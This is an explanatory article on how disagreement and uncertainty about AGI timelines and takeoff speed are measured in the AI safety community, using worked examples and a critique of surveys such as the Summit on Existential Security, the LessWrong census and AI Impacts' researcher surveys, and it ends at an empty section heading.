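# Agreement and disagreement in the AI safety community on AI timelines and takeoff speed, and how to measure them

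## Timelines, takeoff and two kinds of spread

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm. The AI safety community is the loose set of people who do, fund or organise that work at AI companies, universities, independent institutes and policy groups. Many of them publish timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will match people at most intellectual work, a level usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Takeoff speed, which is forecast separately, is how fast AI or its effects will grow once AI reaches some stated level.

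People want to know the community's view on timelines for practical reasons. A researcher who expects AGI in 2028 has little use for a plan to found an academic field, while one who expects it in 2045 has time to see the field mature. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* sketches a world where AI research becomes fully automated only by the end of 2045. In that world, China is about as likely as the United States to be in the lead, and today's safety community has had twenty more years to gather resources and understanding. Timelines also matter to legislators deciding how urgently to act. Many people who have no time to work out a date of their own adopt one from specialists.

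### A timeline is a curve

A complete timeline gives a probability for every year. Take an invented forecaster, Ana, and let AGI mean AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Her probability that such AI exists by the end of a given year runs like this:

| By the end of | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | 2075 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's probability | 5% | 25% | 50% | 62% | 75% | 85% | 90% |

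The probabilities are cumulative, so the figure for 2035 includes the chance that AGI arrives in any earlier year. The table can be used to find the year for a given probability or the probability for a given year, such as 62% for 2040. Ana reaches 25% in 2030, 50% in 2035 and 75% in 2050, so half of her probability lies between 2030 and 2050. Her median date is 2035, meaning she thinks AGI is as likely to come by the end of that year as to come later or never. The figures stop short of 100% because she leaves a 10% chance that AGI comes after 2100 or never.

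Ana's probability rises by 20 points between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030, almost 7 a year, and by 25 points between 2035 and 2050, less than 2 a year. Her single most likely year for AGI, the mode, is where the curve is steepest, around 2029. That is well before her median date, and she gives AGI less than a 25% chance of arriving by then.

Real forecasts have this lopsided shape too. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses the same 90% definition of AGI and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 (his median) and 75% by 2045. His modal scenario has AGI in 2031, so a reader who saw only that scenario would think his timeline was three years shorter than would a reader who saw only the median.

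Journalists have made roughly that mistake. The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes human experts within about two years. In the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), members Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland complain that several newspapers compared their old modal year, 2027, with newer median figures. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI (here, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. Measuring from 2027 instead overstates the change by a year.

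### Arrival and takeoff

Suppose AGI arrives in 2050 and AI systems then improve one another so quickly that superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, follows within six months. This scenario has a long timeline and a fast takeoff, so society would have decades to prepare for AGI but at most six months to react before superintelligence arrives.

Now suppose that AGI arrives in 2028 and superintelligence only in 2043. Hardly anyone is ready in 2028, but people then have fifteen years to study how human-level systems fail and to write laws about them. Judged only by the date of AGI, this would look like the more sudden of the two futures.

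Takeoff forecasts have their own spread. Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance that less than a year will separate AGI from AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, a 50% chance of less than four years, and a 75% chance of less than ten. The median date for such superhuman AI depends on the shapes of the distributions for the AGI date and the gap, and on whether an early AGI would tend to come with a short gap or a long one. It may therefore differ from 2038, the date given by adding the median gap of four years to the median AGI date of 2034.

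*Not all short timelines are created equal*, by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra on Planned Obsolescence, is about how much forecasts can differ because of takeoff alone. She supposes everyone agrees that in 2028 AI will be able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Then she asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year will bring. On a fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, and technologies that would have taken humans centuries follow in months or less. On a slow view, AI must first automate the physical side of its own production, and the same transformation takes some years. She suspects that many sceptics about AI risk expect research to go modestly faster or keep its present pace. People with any of these views could give the same answer to a question about when AGI will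 arrive.

Cotra adds that, in practice, slower takeoff probably goes with later arrival. Forethought likewise expects a slower takeoff in its 2045 scenario. The central argument of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is instead that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. Because the direction of the link is disputed, nobody can safely infer a person's view of takeoff from that person's timeline.

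The vocabulary adds to the confusion. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* describes how its writer long assumed that a "slow" takeoff was one that took more calendar time, when people were using the word to mean a smooth one. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom the post credits with popularising the term, happened to expect both a smooth takeoff and later dates.

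Timelines and takeoff speed also both depend on how a forecaster defines AGI. Cotra observes that the people with the very shortest timelines tend to have a milder "AGI" in mind. If a forecaster adopts a weaker definition that AGI will meet three years sooner, the gap between AGI and superintelligence grows by three years, so their timeline gets shorter and their takeoff slower even though their beliefs about the world haven't changed.

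### Uncertainty and disagreement

Ana's curve is wide because of her own uncertainty. Disagreement is the distance between different people's forecasts, and it can be large when uncertainty is small, or small when uncertainty is large.

If five people all hold exactly Ana's curve, they don't disagree at all, and each gives a median date of 2035. But each is still very uncertain, giving AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 25% chance of arriving after 2050 or never. People share a median date whenever their curves cross 50% in the same year, even if one curve is steep and another shallow. People who have read the same thin evidence may well settle on the same median and the same wide margins. Five people with medians scattered from 2028 to 2060, each sure of their own date to within a year, would show the opposite pattern of wide disagreement and little individual uncertainty.

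Economists ran into this with forecasts of inflation and growth. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, used survey data in which the same forecasters gave both a single figure and a set of probabilities. On average the two kinds of answer agreed closely, but the spread of the single figures tended to understate the uncertainty that the forecasters expressed in their probabilities. Zarnowitz (1992), in a later chapter of the same title, noted that most economic predictions give one value without probabilities, so readers can't tell whether forecasters who agree are also confident.

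Some arithmetic gives an idea of how large the understatement can be. If an analyst pools several people's distributions with equal weight, the variance of the pool equals the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. Let three people have mean dates of 2032, 2035 and 2038, each with a standard deviation of 15 years. The means have a variance of 6, a standard deviation of about 2.4 years. The pool has a variance of 225 + 6 = 231, a standard deviation of about 15.2 years. Someone who collected only the central dates would see 2.4 years of spread and miss nearly all the doubt. (A timeline that leaves room for "never" has no mean, which is one reason why forecasters prefer medians and percentiles. The exact sum then fails, but the central dates can still hide the doubt.)

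In a 2026 online discussion of a survey of people attending a summit on existential risk, one commenter confused the two kinds of spread. Half of the respondents had given median dates for AGI between 2031 and 2036, with AGI defined as AI that could automate over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy. The commenter thought the survey understated the variance in timelines and cited Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast for superintelligence, which had a 10th percentile of 2027 and a 90th percentile of 2195. Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles were 2028 and 2165. Another participant replied that each of these ranges described one person's beliefs, whereas the survey had reported many people's medians.

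The reply was correct. Kokotajlo's range means he gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195 or never. The range describes his own uncertainty, so a five-year spread between other people's medians does not contradict it. His disagreement with Lifland was much smaller. According to the AI Futures Project, their median dates for AGI that January were December 2030 and January 2035, about four years apart. The commenter conceded the point and turned to evidence of the right kind, a far larger survey in which AI researchers' median dates lay decades apart. That comparison has its own weakness, since it involves different people and a different milestone.

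Forecasters can also become more certain while their dates barely change. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, reported that their timelines had become only slightly shorter but that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Their model gave a 70% chance by January 2030, and nearly 90% by January 2035, of an "automated coder", an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human programmers. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80% in his own forecast, which roughly doubled the chance of a date after 2034. The group also decided that its forecasts would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so the January and August ranges are not strictly comparable.

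### What "consensus" could mean

Give Ana two colleagues, Ben and Chloe, who use her definition of AGI.

| | 25% point | Median date | 75% point | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2040 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 | 25% | 62% | Extends the trend in what AI can do |
| Ben | 2034 | 2036 | 2038 | 2% | 90% | Expects data centres to reach the necessary size by then |
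| Chloe | 2029 | 2034 | 2052 | 30% | 60% | Trusts Ana |

Zarnowitz and Lambros used "consensus" to mean agreement among single-figure predictions. These three have a consensus in that sense, since their median dates are 2034, 2035 and 2036. Someone who asked only for their median dates would report that the group expects AGI in the mid-2030s.

Ben's forecast matches Ana's and Chloe's at 2035 but differs before and after. Ana and Chloe see a real chance of AGI by 2030 and would fund emergency plans now. Ben puts that chance at 2% and would probably spend the money elsewhere. After 2040, Ben is almost certain that AGI will have arrived, while Ana and Chloe still see almost a 40% chance that it won't have. For a funder deciding what to pay for this year, the difference at 2030 matters more than the match at 2035.

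People who differ on the details may still share a bound, such as "AGI before 2040 is likely". If "likely" means more than 50%, all three accept it. If it means more than two thirds, only Ben does, and the earliest date that all three would call likely is about 2045. The earliest year by which everyone in a group gives at least a 50% chance is the latest of their median dates, so one member can set the bound for all. *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from 2023, gives estimates by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of the research institute Epoch for when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away. All three therefore gave at least even odds within 40 years, although their medians were far apart. If Erdil's median had been 15 years, the shared bound would have been 15 years too.

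The last kind of agreement is agreement on reasons, and Ana and Ben have almost none. If construction of data centres slips by five years, Ben moves his median date to 2041, while Ana may not move hers at all. Their medians matched only because two different arguments happened to lead to the same date. Chloe bases her answer on Ana's, so it adds another person to the consensus but no evidence. Many real forecasters also rely partly on someone else's forecast. For example, Alexander says on Astral Codex Ten that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, leaning towards Lifland's later dates.

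People can also share reasons and still give different dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland work with the same model and follow much the same evidence. Both moved their forecasts earlier when AI coding improved faster than they had expected. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, which left them still two years apart.

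## What surveys of the AI safety community report on timelines

The survey that the online commenter misread came from the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leading figures in work on threats to humanity's survival. The organisers polled attendees in February, ahead of the 2026 meeting, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published.

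Each person gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI and could add the year for a 25% chance. In the survey, AGI meant that machines could be built to do over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than human workers, even if no employer had yet adopted them.

| | Year for a 50% chance | Year for a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 59 | 48 |
| Median | 2033 | 2030 |
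| Mean | 2034 | 2030 |
| Middle half of answers | 2031 to 2036 | 2028 to 2031 |
| Full range | 2027 to 2045 | 2026 to 2040 |

Thirteen of the 59 (22%) had a median date of 2030 or earlier, 30 (51%) had one from 2031 to 2035, and the other 16 (27%) had one from 2036 to 2045.

The 22% is the share of respondents who think AGI by 2030 is at least as likely as not. It is easy to confuse with the typical respondent's own probability of AGI by 2030, which was 25%.

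Answers to the 25% question also give some indication of individual uncertainty. Their median is three years before the median answer for 50%. A person with exactly those two dates would go from 25% to 50% in three years, or about eight percentage points a year, while Ana takes five years. The comparison is rough because eleven people skipped the optional question, and the gap between two group medians may differ from the typical gap within one person's answers.

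The organisers did not ask for a 75% date. Someone who answered 2030 and 2033 might be nearly certain of AGI by 2037 or might see a 30% chance that it never comes. Scott Alexander's curve, like Ana's, climbs more slowly after the median date than before it. If many attendees have curves of that shape, the survey measured only the steep part of their curves and not the long tail.

The guest list also favours one cluster of organisations, according to critics, and the organisers acknowledge that publishing only the answers of people who consented adds further bias. Some respondents said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had excluded physical jobs.

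### Timelines, risk and money

The same 59 people estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher probabilities, with a correlation of −0.25 between expected AGI date and estimated risk.

A correlation of −1 would mean that the risk estimates fell along a straight line as the dates got later, and 0 would mean no straight-line relation. Squaring −0.25 gives about 0.06, so differences in timeline account for roughly 6% of the variance in the risk estimates, and other disagreements account for the rest.

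The risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Given the correlation of −0.25, someone whose AGI date was one standard deviation later than average (about four years, judging by the middle half of the answers) would be expected to give a risk only 0.25 × 24 = 6 points lower. Among respondents who gave the same date, the risk estimates would still have a standard deviation of about 23 points.

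With a correlation of −0.25 between dates and risks, and assuming the answers follow a bell curve, the person with the earlier date in a randomly chosen pair of respondents would give the higher risk about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Even this weak relationship is uncertain with 59 people. If they were a random sample from a larger group, the 95% confidence interval for that group's correlation would run from about −0.48 to about zero.

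Respondents with earlier and later timelines differed more clearly on spending. Respondents rated several risks from −2 (the community should spend much less on it) to +2 (much more). The average for takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, was −0.14, a slight preference for spending less. Respondents with a median date of 2032 or earlier leaned towards spending more, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards spending less and accounted for almost all of the negative average.

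The survey can't show that expecting AGI within six years caused people to want more spent on keeping it under control, though the preference makes sense given that expectation. One critic of the survey guessed that some people had answered as if every budget could grow, while others had assumed a fixed total. Of the 59, 43 wanted more spent on the danger of people using AI to seize power, and any of them who assumed a fixed total had to mark down spending on something else.

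### Other polls of the community

Other polls have mostly been informal. In *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* (2020), fourteen people posted probability curves for when human-level AGI would arrive. The thread ran on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI where many safety researchers write. The organisers pooled the curves, giving more weight to comments with more votes, and the result gave a 50% chance of human-level AGI by June 2047.

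*Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, the organisers' review, reports individual medians ranging from June 2030 to after 2100. Some of the spread arose because participants chose their own milestones. One required an AGI to make no "silly" mistakes, another used a forecasting site's criteria, which included a version of the Turing test, and a third forecast "transformative AI" instead. The organisers said they were sharing the combined figures mostly out of curiosity.

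LessWrong has also run a census of its readers on and off since 2009. Turnout was 3,083 in 2016, 61 in 2020, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. The 2023 census asked by what year AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do. The median answer was 2030, although 31 of the 425 people who answered gave 2023 or an earlier year, implying that AI could already do them. The census also asks for the year of "the singularity" without defining the term, which usually means the point where AI drives change too fast for people to follow.

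The respondents are readers of a forum where people discuss AI safety, and many of them work in other fields. In 2024, the survey asked whether they considered themselves members of the AI alignment community. Of those who answered, 24% said yes, 29% chose "sorta" and 47% said no.

The *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum reused the two census questions but offered 21 fixed answers, from 2026 to "never". The median for expert-level intellectual tasks was 2035, or about 2034 if people could have picked any year. About 15% expected that level by 2030. The median for the singularity was 2038.5, halfway between the neighbouring options of 2037 and 2040.

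Surveys of effective altruism's leaders add little information about AI timelines. Before the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering of people who run the movement's organisations, 41 of 45 invitees completed a questionnaire. Its nearest question was how far the case for community-building depended on a significant chance of timelines beyond 2040, but it did not measure whether respondents expected timelines that long. The organisers also contacted 54 AI safety experts about talent, infrastructure and the field's relationship with effective altruism, and 19 replied. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked 25 attendees about funding, skills and hiring.

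Other polls cover narrower or neighbouring groups, including one of staff at METR, which tests AI systems, and one by the company AE Studio. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* draws on a survey of mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% by 2040. HLMI usually means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI describes such timelines as fairly common in AI safety.

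This section lists the polls that produced a community median. Polls from before 2025 are marked as historical because respondents' views may have changed a lot since then.

| Poll | Date | Answers | Who answered | What they were dating | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* | 2020 (history) | 14 | Volunteers on LessWrong | "Human-level AGI", as each person understood it | 2047, from a vote-weighted pool | Individual medians from 2030 to after 2100 |
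| LessWrong census | 2023 (history) | 425 | Readers who chose to take it | AI able to do intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do | 2030 | Middle half 2026 to 2035 |
| LessWrong census | 2023 (history) | 397 | As above | "The singularity", undefined | 2040 | Middle half 2033 to 2060 |
| LessWrong census | 2024 (history) | 201 | As above | "The singularity", undefined | 2040 | Middle half 2032 to 2060 |
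| *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* | About 2025–26 | – | Effective Altruism Forum users who chose to vote | Same expert-task question as the 2023 census | 2035 | About 15% by 2030 |
| *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* | About 2025–26 | – | As above | "The singularity", undefined | 2038.5 | – |
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | 59 | Invited leaders who agreed to publication | AI able to automate over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 | Middle half 2031 to 2036; range 2027 to 2045 |

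The census and forum questions asked "by what year" something would happen without specifying a probability. One person may have given a median date, another the single most likely year, and a third a year by which they felt fairly sure it would happen.

The medians are less affected by extreme answers than the means. In 2024 the average census answer for the singularity was the year 2677, because a few people gave very distant dates. When the census organiser removed eight answers that were in the past or beyond the year 3000, the average dropped to 2062 and the median stayed at 2040.

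### Whether minds have changed

The surveys use different milestones for AGI, so hardly any of the apparent trend in their medians can be trusted. If the milestones are treated as one, the median moves from 2047 in 2020 to 2030 in 2023, then back out to 2035 and 2033.

The 2020 thread and the Summit had different participants and milestones, and their medians were calculated differently. The thread's 2047 median is the date when one pooled curve crossed 50%, while the Summit's 2033 is the median of 59 personal medians. The pooled curve's most likely date was November 2033, so someone who compared that date with the Summit's median could argue that timelines hadn't changed in six years.

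Forecasts have probably moved somewhat earlier. The latest median forecast from anyone at the Summit, 2045, is earlier than the middle of the 2020 pool, and at least one forecaster in 2020 had a median after 2100. The choice of guests is unlikely to explain all of that difference. But the fourteen-year gap between 2047 and 2033 doesn't measure how much any individual's forecast changed.

The 2023 census and the later forum polls used the same wording, so wording doesn't explain the differences in their results. The date for expert-level AI was five years later in the forum polls, and the date for the singularity was a year and a half earlier. A simpler explanation than a trend is that the two forums have different users. The fixed list of answers may also have steered people towards certain years, and neither poll can separate these effects from a real change over time.

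The soundest comparison is between the singularity answers in the 2023 and 2024 censuses, because the same organiser put the same question to readers of the same site. The median stayed at 2040, the first quartile moved from 2033 to 2032, and the third quartile did not change. The organiser's *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census Request for Comments* copied the 2024 questions, and its list of the main changes did not include dropping the singularity question.

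Even this census had different respondents in 2023 and 2024. Among those who answered a question about earlier censuses, 31% said in 2023 that they had taken one before, compared with 52% in 2024. As an extreme example, suppose every repeat respondent always answers 2045 and every newcomer always answers 2032. The median would then move from 2032 to 2045 between the two censuses, although nobody had changed their mind. In the real census, people could instead have changed their dates while the change in who took part cancelled out the effect on the median.

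A group's median date for AGI can stay the same while its members' opinions change. Suppose Ana's median is 2035, and she gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If 2027 ends without AGI, she has to spread that 5% over later dates, which moves her median to about 2036 even if she has learned nothing else. A group whose median stays the same year after year, while AGI fails to arrive, must therefore be taking in other news that points to an earlier date.

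### Asking the same people again

None of the polls in the table followed the same people from one round to the next. A survey of machine learning researchers, a different and much larger profession, shows how much this can matter. In 2016, researchers collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2058. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers newly contacted in 2019 put that date at 2060, which is not a statistically significant difference. Someone with only these two separate samples would conclude that opinion had barely changed.

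The 2019 team also resurveyed people from the 2016 survey, and their combined forecast had moved back fourteen years, from 2062 to 2076. The medians from fresh samples differed by two years. People who agree to take a survey again may not be typical, so the result doesn't prove that the whole profession had shifted. It does show that similar medians from different people are weak evidence that individuals kept the same forecasts.

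The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the problem by keeping a standing panel, LEAP, of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the institute asked its panellists again about AI's effect on society by 2040, a question it had first asked in summer 2025. But the panel is much broader than the AI safety community, so changes in its views can't be taken as changes in the community's.

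The evidence that people in the AI safety community have changed their minds comes from individuals. Two participants in the 2020 thread revised their forecasts in the comments. One of them, Ethan Perez, started with a median of 2046. An organiser then computed a new curve for him that gave another participant's forecast 60% of the weight, which moved the median to 2040. Perez thought the mixture represented his beliefs better, though he worried that it counted some routes to AGI twice.

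More recently, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecasts later and then earlier again within about a year, and a yearly poll could have missed most of these changes.

The Summit organisers could learn a lot by sending the same question to the same 59 people again. Suppose the respondents' median dates have a standard deviation of four years. Surveying two separate random samples of 59 people, a year apart, would give the change in the average date with a margin of error of about 1.4 years either way. If the same 59 people answered twice, and mostly stayed in the same order from earliest to latest date (a correlation of 0.9 between rounds), the margin would shrink to about half a year.

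## Who is counted, and how other groups answer

Polling the same 59 people again would show whether they had changed their minds, but not whether their views represent the wider AI safety community. Political pollsters can check a sample against the electoral roll, but AI safety has no register of members, so whoever sends out the invitations decides, in effect, who counts as part of the community.

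Even people close to the community are unsure where it ends. In the 2024 LessWrong census, either a quarter or just over half of respondents could be counted as members, depending on how the organiser treated those who answered "sorta". The Centre for Effective Altruism used a guest list to decide whom to count, while other pollsters have used employers or publication records. Each choice brings in people with different AI timelines.

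### The Summit's guest list

One critic of the Summit survey wrote that the organisers had mostly invited people whose views matched those common in effective altruism, Constellation (a shared research office in Berkeley) and Trajan House (an office in Oxford). The critic guessed that this cluster accounts for about 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk. Some of its central members had also written memos that guests could read before the event. If guests read them before filling in the questionnaire, their agreement might mostly reflect the memos' influence.

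The organiser accepted that the guest list was selective, as expected for an event on existential risk, but doubted that the memos had much effect. Guests voted on the memos, and their favourites soon replaced the organisers' picks at the top of the reading list. Many guests probably answered the survey before reading much, though the organiser did not have full data on which came first.

The memos are more likely to have influenced the answers about spending than those about dates. The critic was referring to memos that argued for more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, and most respondents wanted more of this work. The critic did not claim that any memo had argued for a particular AGI date. But the choice of guests could have affected every answer.

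Another commenter thought the organiser had missed the point, and named five other clusters that also care about existential risk. People around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit, tend to think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. Pause AI campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. A third cluster is academic machine learning researchers who study safety. A fourth, looser group works on interactions among many AI systems, companies and governments, and on the social and political side of safety. The commenter belonged to this group and admitted that it has no clear edges. People around Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are more in favour of racing to build advanced AI than the Summit's core cluster is.

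One attendee judged that about two and a half of the five clusters were decently represented. The published results do not give dates by cluster, so readers can't tell whether more guests from the other clusters would have moved the median of 2033, or in which direction.

The commenter who listed the clusters was more worried that an event as large as the Summit averages the answers of the few people who shape each cluster's views with those of many less influential guests. The commenter suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the people in each cluster who most strongly oppose the prevailing view. That check would suit a debate, but choosing survey respondents this way would introduce a new bias, because people picked for their dissent are no more typical of their clusters than people picked for their agreement.

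Journalists also select whom they quote. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (November 2026) collected warnings from some of the field's most alarmed and influential figures. Daniel Kokotajlo now thought that AI would start improving itself explosively in 2027 after all, and Paul Christiano saw a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. According to the article, most of the community still thought such extreme risks were more likely to be a few years away than a few months. Someone who read only the quoted warnings would think the community expected catastrophe sooner than most of its members did.

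Mother Jones also said that alarm in the community had risen sharply over the preceding weeks. One cause was a report by four METR researchers who had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was already very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, though Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The Summit's guests had answered nine months earlier, and some may have changed their predicted dates since then.

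### Who joins in the first place

Some selection happens before anyone chooses whom to survey, because a person who expects AGI in 2100 has less reason to give up another career for AI safety than one who expects it in 2032.

Differences in who enters AI safety can make short timelines more common in the field than among the people it recruits from, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 200 of 1,000 computer science graduates expect AGI within ten years. If 5% of those 200 go into AI safety, and 1% of the other 800, the field gains ten people with short timelines and eight with longer ones. A perfect survey of all eighteen would find that 56% expect AGI within ten years, compared with 20% of the graduates.

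Labels also affect who is counted. People who worry about AI's current harms and don't think AGI is imminent often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Mother Jones likewise observes that a group of non-profits worried mainly about existential risk has nearly monopolised the term "AI safety".

A group's make-up can greatly affect its estimates of risk. The lowest answer at the Summit was a 5% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants were superforecasters and specialists in various risks, seven people put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. Among the rest, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. The tournament's question left out disempowerment, which would lower the answers somewhat,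 but hardly enough to explain the gap. The tournament included people who see almost no danger, who were missing from the Summit's published answers.

Events on AI risk also attract worried people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers. Before the event, the audience's median answer for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% band, compared with a median of 5% among the researchers in 2023. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection and partly to a change in the question, the use of bands instead of free answers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

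The community's early dates could still be right, because people who have studied the evidence most closely may be more likely both to join the community and to forecast accurately. Selection can also make forecasts from universities later, if the researchers who expect AGI soonest leave for AI companies.

### A survey by employer

An older survey of the community recruited people through their workplaces. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions, neither of them about timelines, to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations. He first asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

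Of the 117 people asked, 44 (38%) answered. The other 73 are a majority, so their answers could have put the median of the whole group almost anywhere. Suppose 22 of the 44 had given a risk above some level. The share of all 117 above that level could then be as low as 19%, if none of the other 73 would have given a risk that high, or as high as 81%, if all of them would have. The real share is probably nowhere near either extreme, but the 44 answers aren't enough to determine it.

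Bensinger also asked people about their organisation and type of work. Forty-four answers divided among six organisations leave about seven for each, and one or two people can shift the median of a group that small. He posted the questions separately so that readers could write down their predictions before seeing the results. These predictions measure what people believe the community thinks, which may differ from what its members say in a survey.

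### Authors of AI papers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, sends its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) to people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals, whether or not they work on safety. For the 2016 wave, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the team contacted 1,634 people who had published at the machine learning conferences NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded.

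AI Impacts collected answers for the latest wave in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the same final number and calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although it lists 2,778 respondents for the 2023 wave.

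In each wave, the team combined the answers into a single year by which the group as a whole gave HLMI a 50% chance.

| Wave | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The 2022 wave has two dates because AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave 2059, while the later journal paper by Korzekwa and colleagues implies 2060, thirteen years after the 2023 wave's date of 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) is an earlier version of that journal paper. The 2042 date comes from Portfolio. All these dates are for HLMI. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098.

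The last two columns show different amounts of change. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote that the timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016, comparing a wait of 45 years with one of 37. Six of those eight years were time that had passed, so the expected date had moved only two years earlier. Between 2016 and 2024, the wait shrank by 27 years and the date moved 19 years earlier. Twelve or thirteen of those 19 years came between 2022 and 2023.

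The forecasts may have moved partly because different people were invited. Invitees came from two conferences in 2016 and from six venues in the latest wave, and people who publish at the added venues may have different views. The 2019 attempt to follow the same people can't show whether this affected the forecasts, because *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that their fourteen-year shift was not statistically significant, probably because so few of them took part.

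### The nine in ten who did not answer

Critics charge that ESPAI's respondents select themselves. Researchers who are excited or frightened by AGI may be more willing to answer a questionnaire about it than those who find the subject silly. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey dwelt on baseless speculation about extinction without giving a mechanism. Grace replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. Van Erven was complaining about the questions, but people who share his view may well be less likely to answer.

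AI Impacts took steps to reduce and measure this bias. Korzekwa and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 wave at similar rates. This is evidence against some kinds of bias, such as one career group being overrepresented, but it can't rule out that researchers with certain opinions were more likely to respond within each group.

Suppose a survey goes to 500 researchers at universities and 500 in industry. In each group, 100 people expect AGI within ten years, and 20% of them answer, compared with 7.5% of the other 400. Each group returns 20 + 30 = 50 answers, so both have a response rate of 10%, and comparing the two rates doesn't reveal a problem. Yet people who expect AGI within ten years give 40% of the answers, though they are 20% of those invited.

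AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's findings on extinction by pointing out that four versions of the question got similar answers. That is a good reply to the concern that the findings depend on wording. But respondents decided whether to take part before they saw any version, so the similar answers don't show that respondents are typical.

Judging by respondents' other answers, frightened researchers probably don't dominate the sample. According to Portfolio, 34% of the 2024 respondents said a faster pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 29% chose the current pace and 34% a slower one. The median respondent put the risk of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10%, well below the Summit's 25%. The sample could still lean toward early timelines, because enthusiastic and frightened researchers could both expect AGI early and both be keen to answer.

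### Researchers inside AI companies

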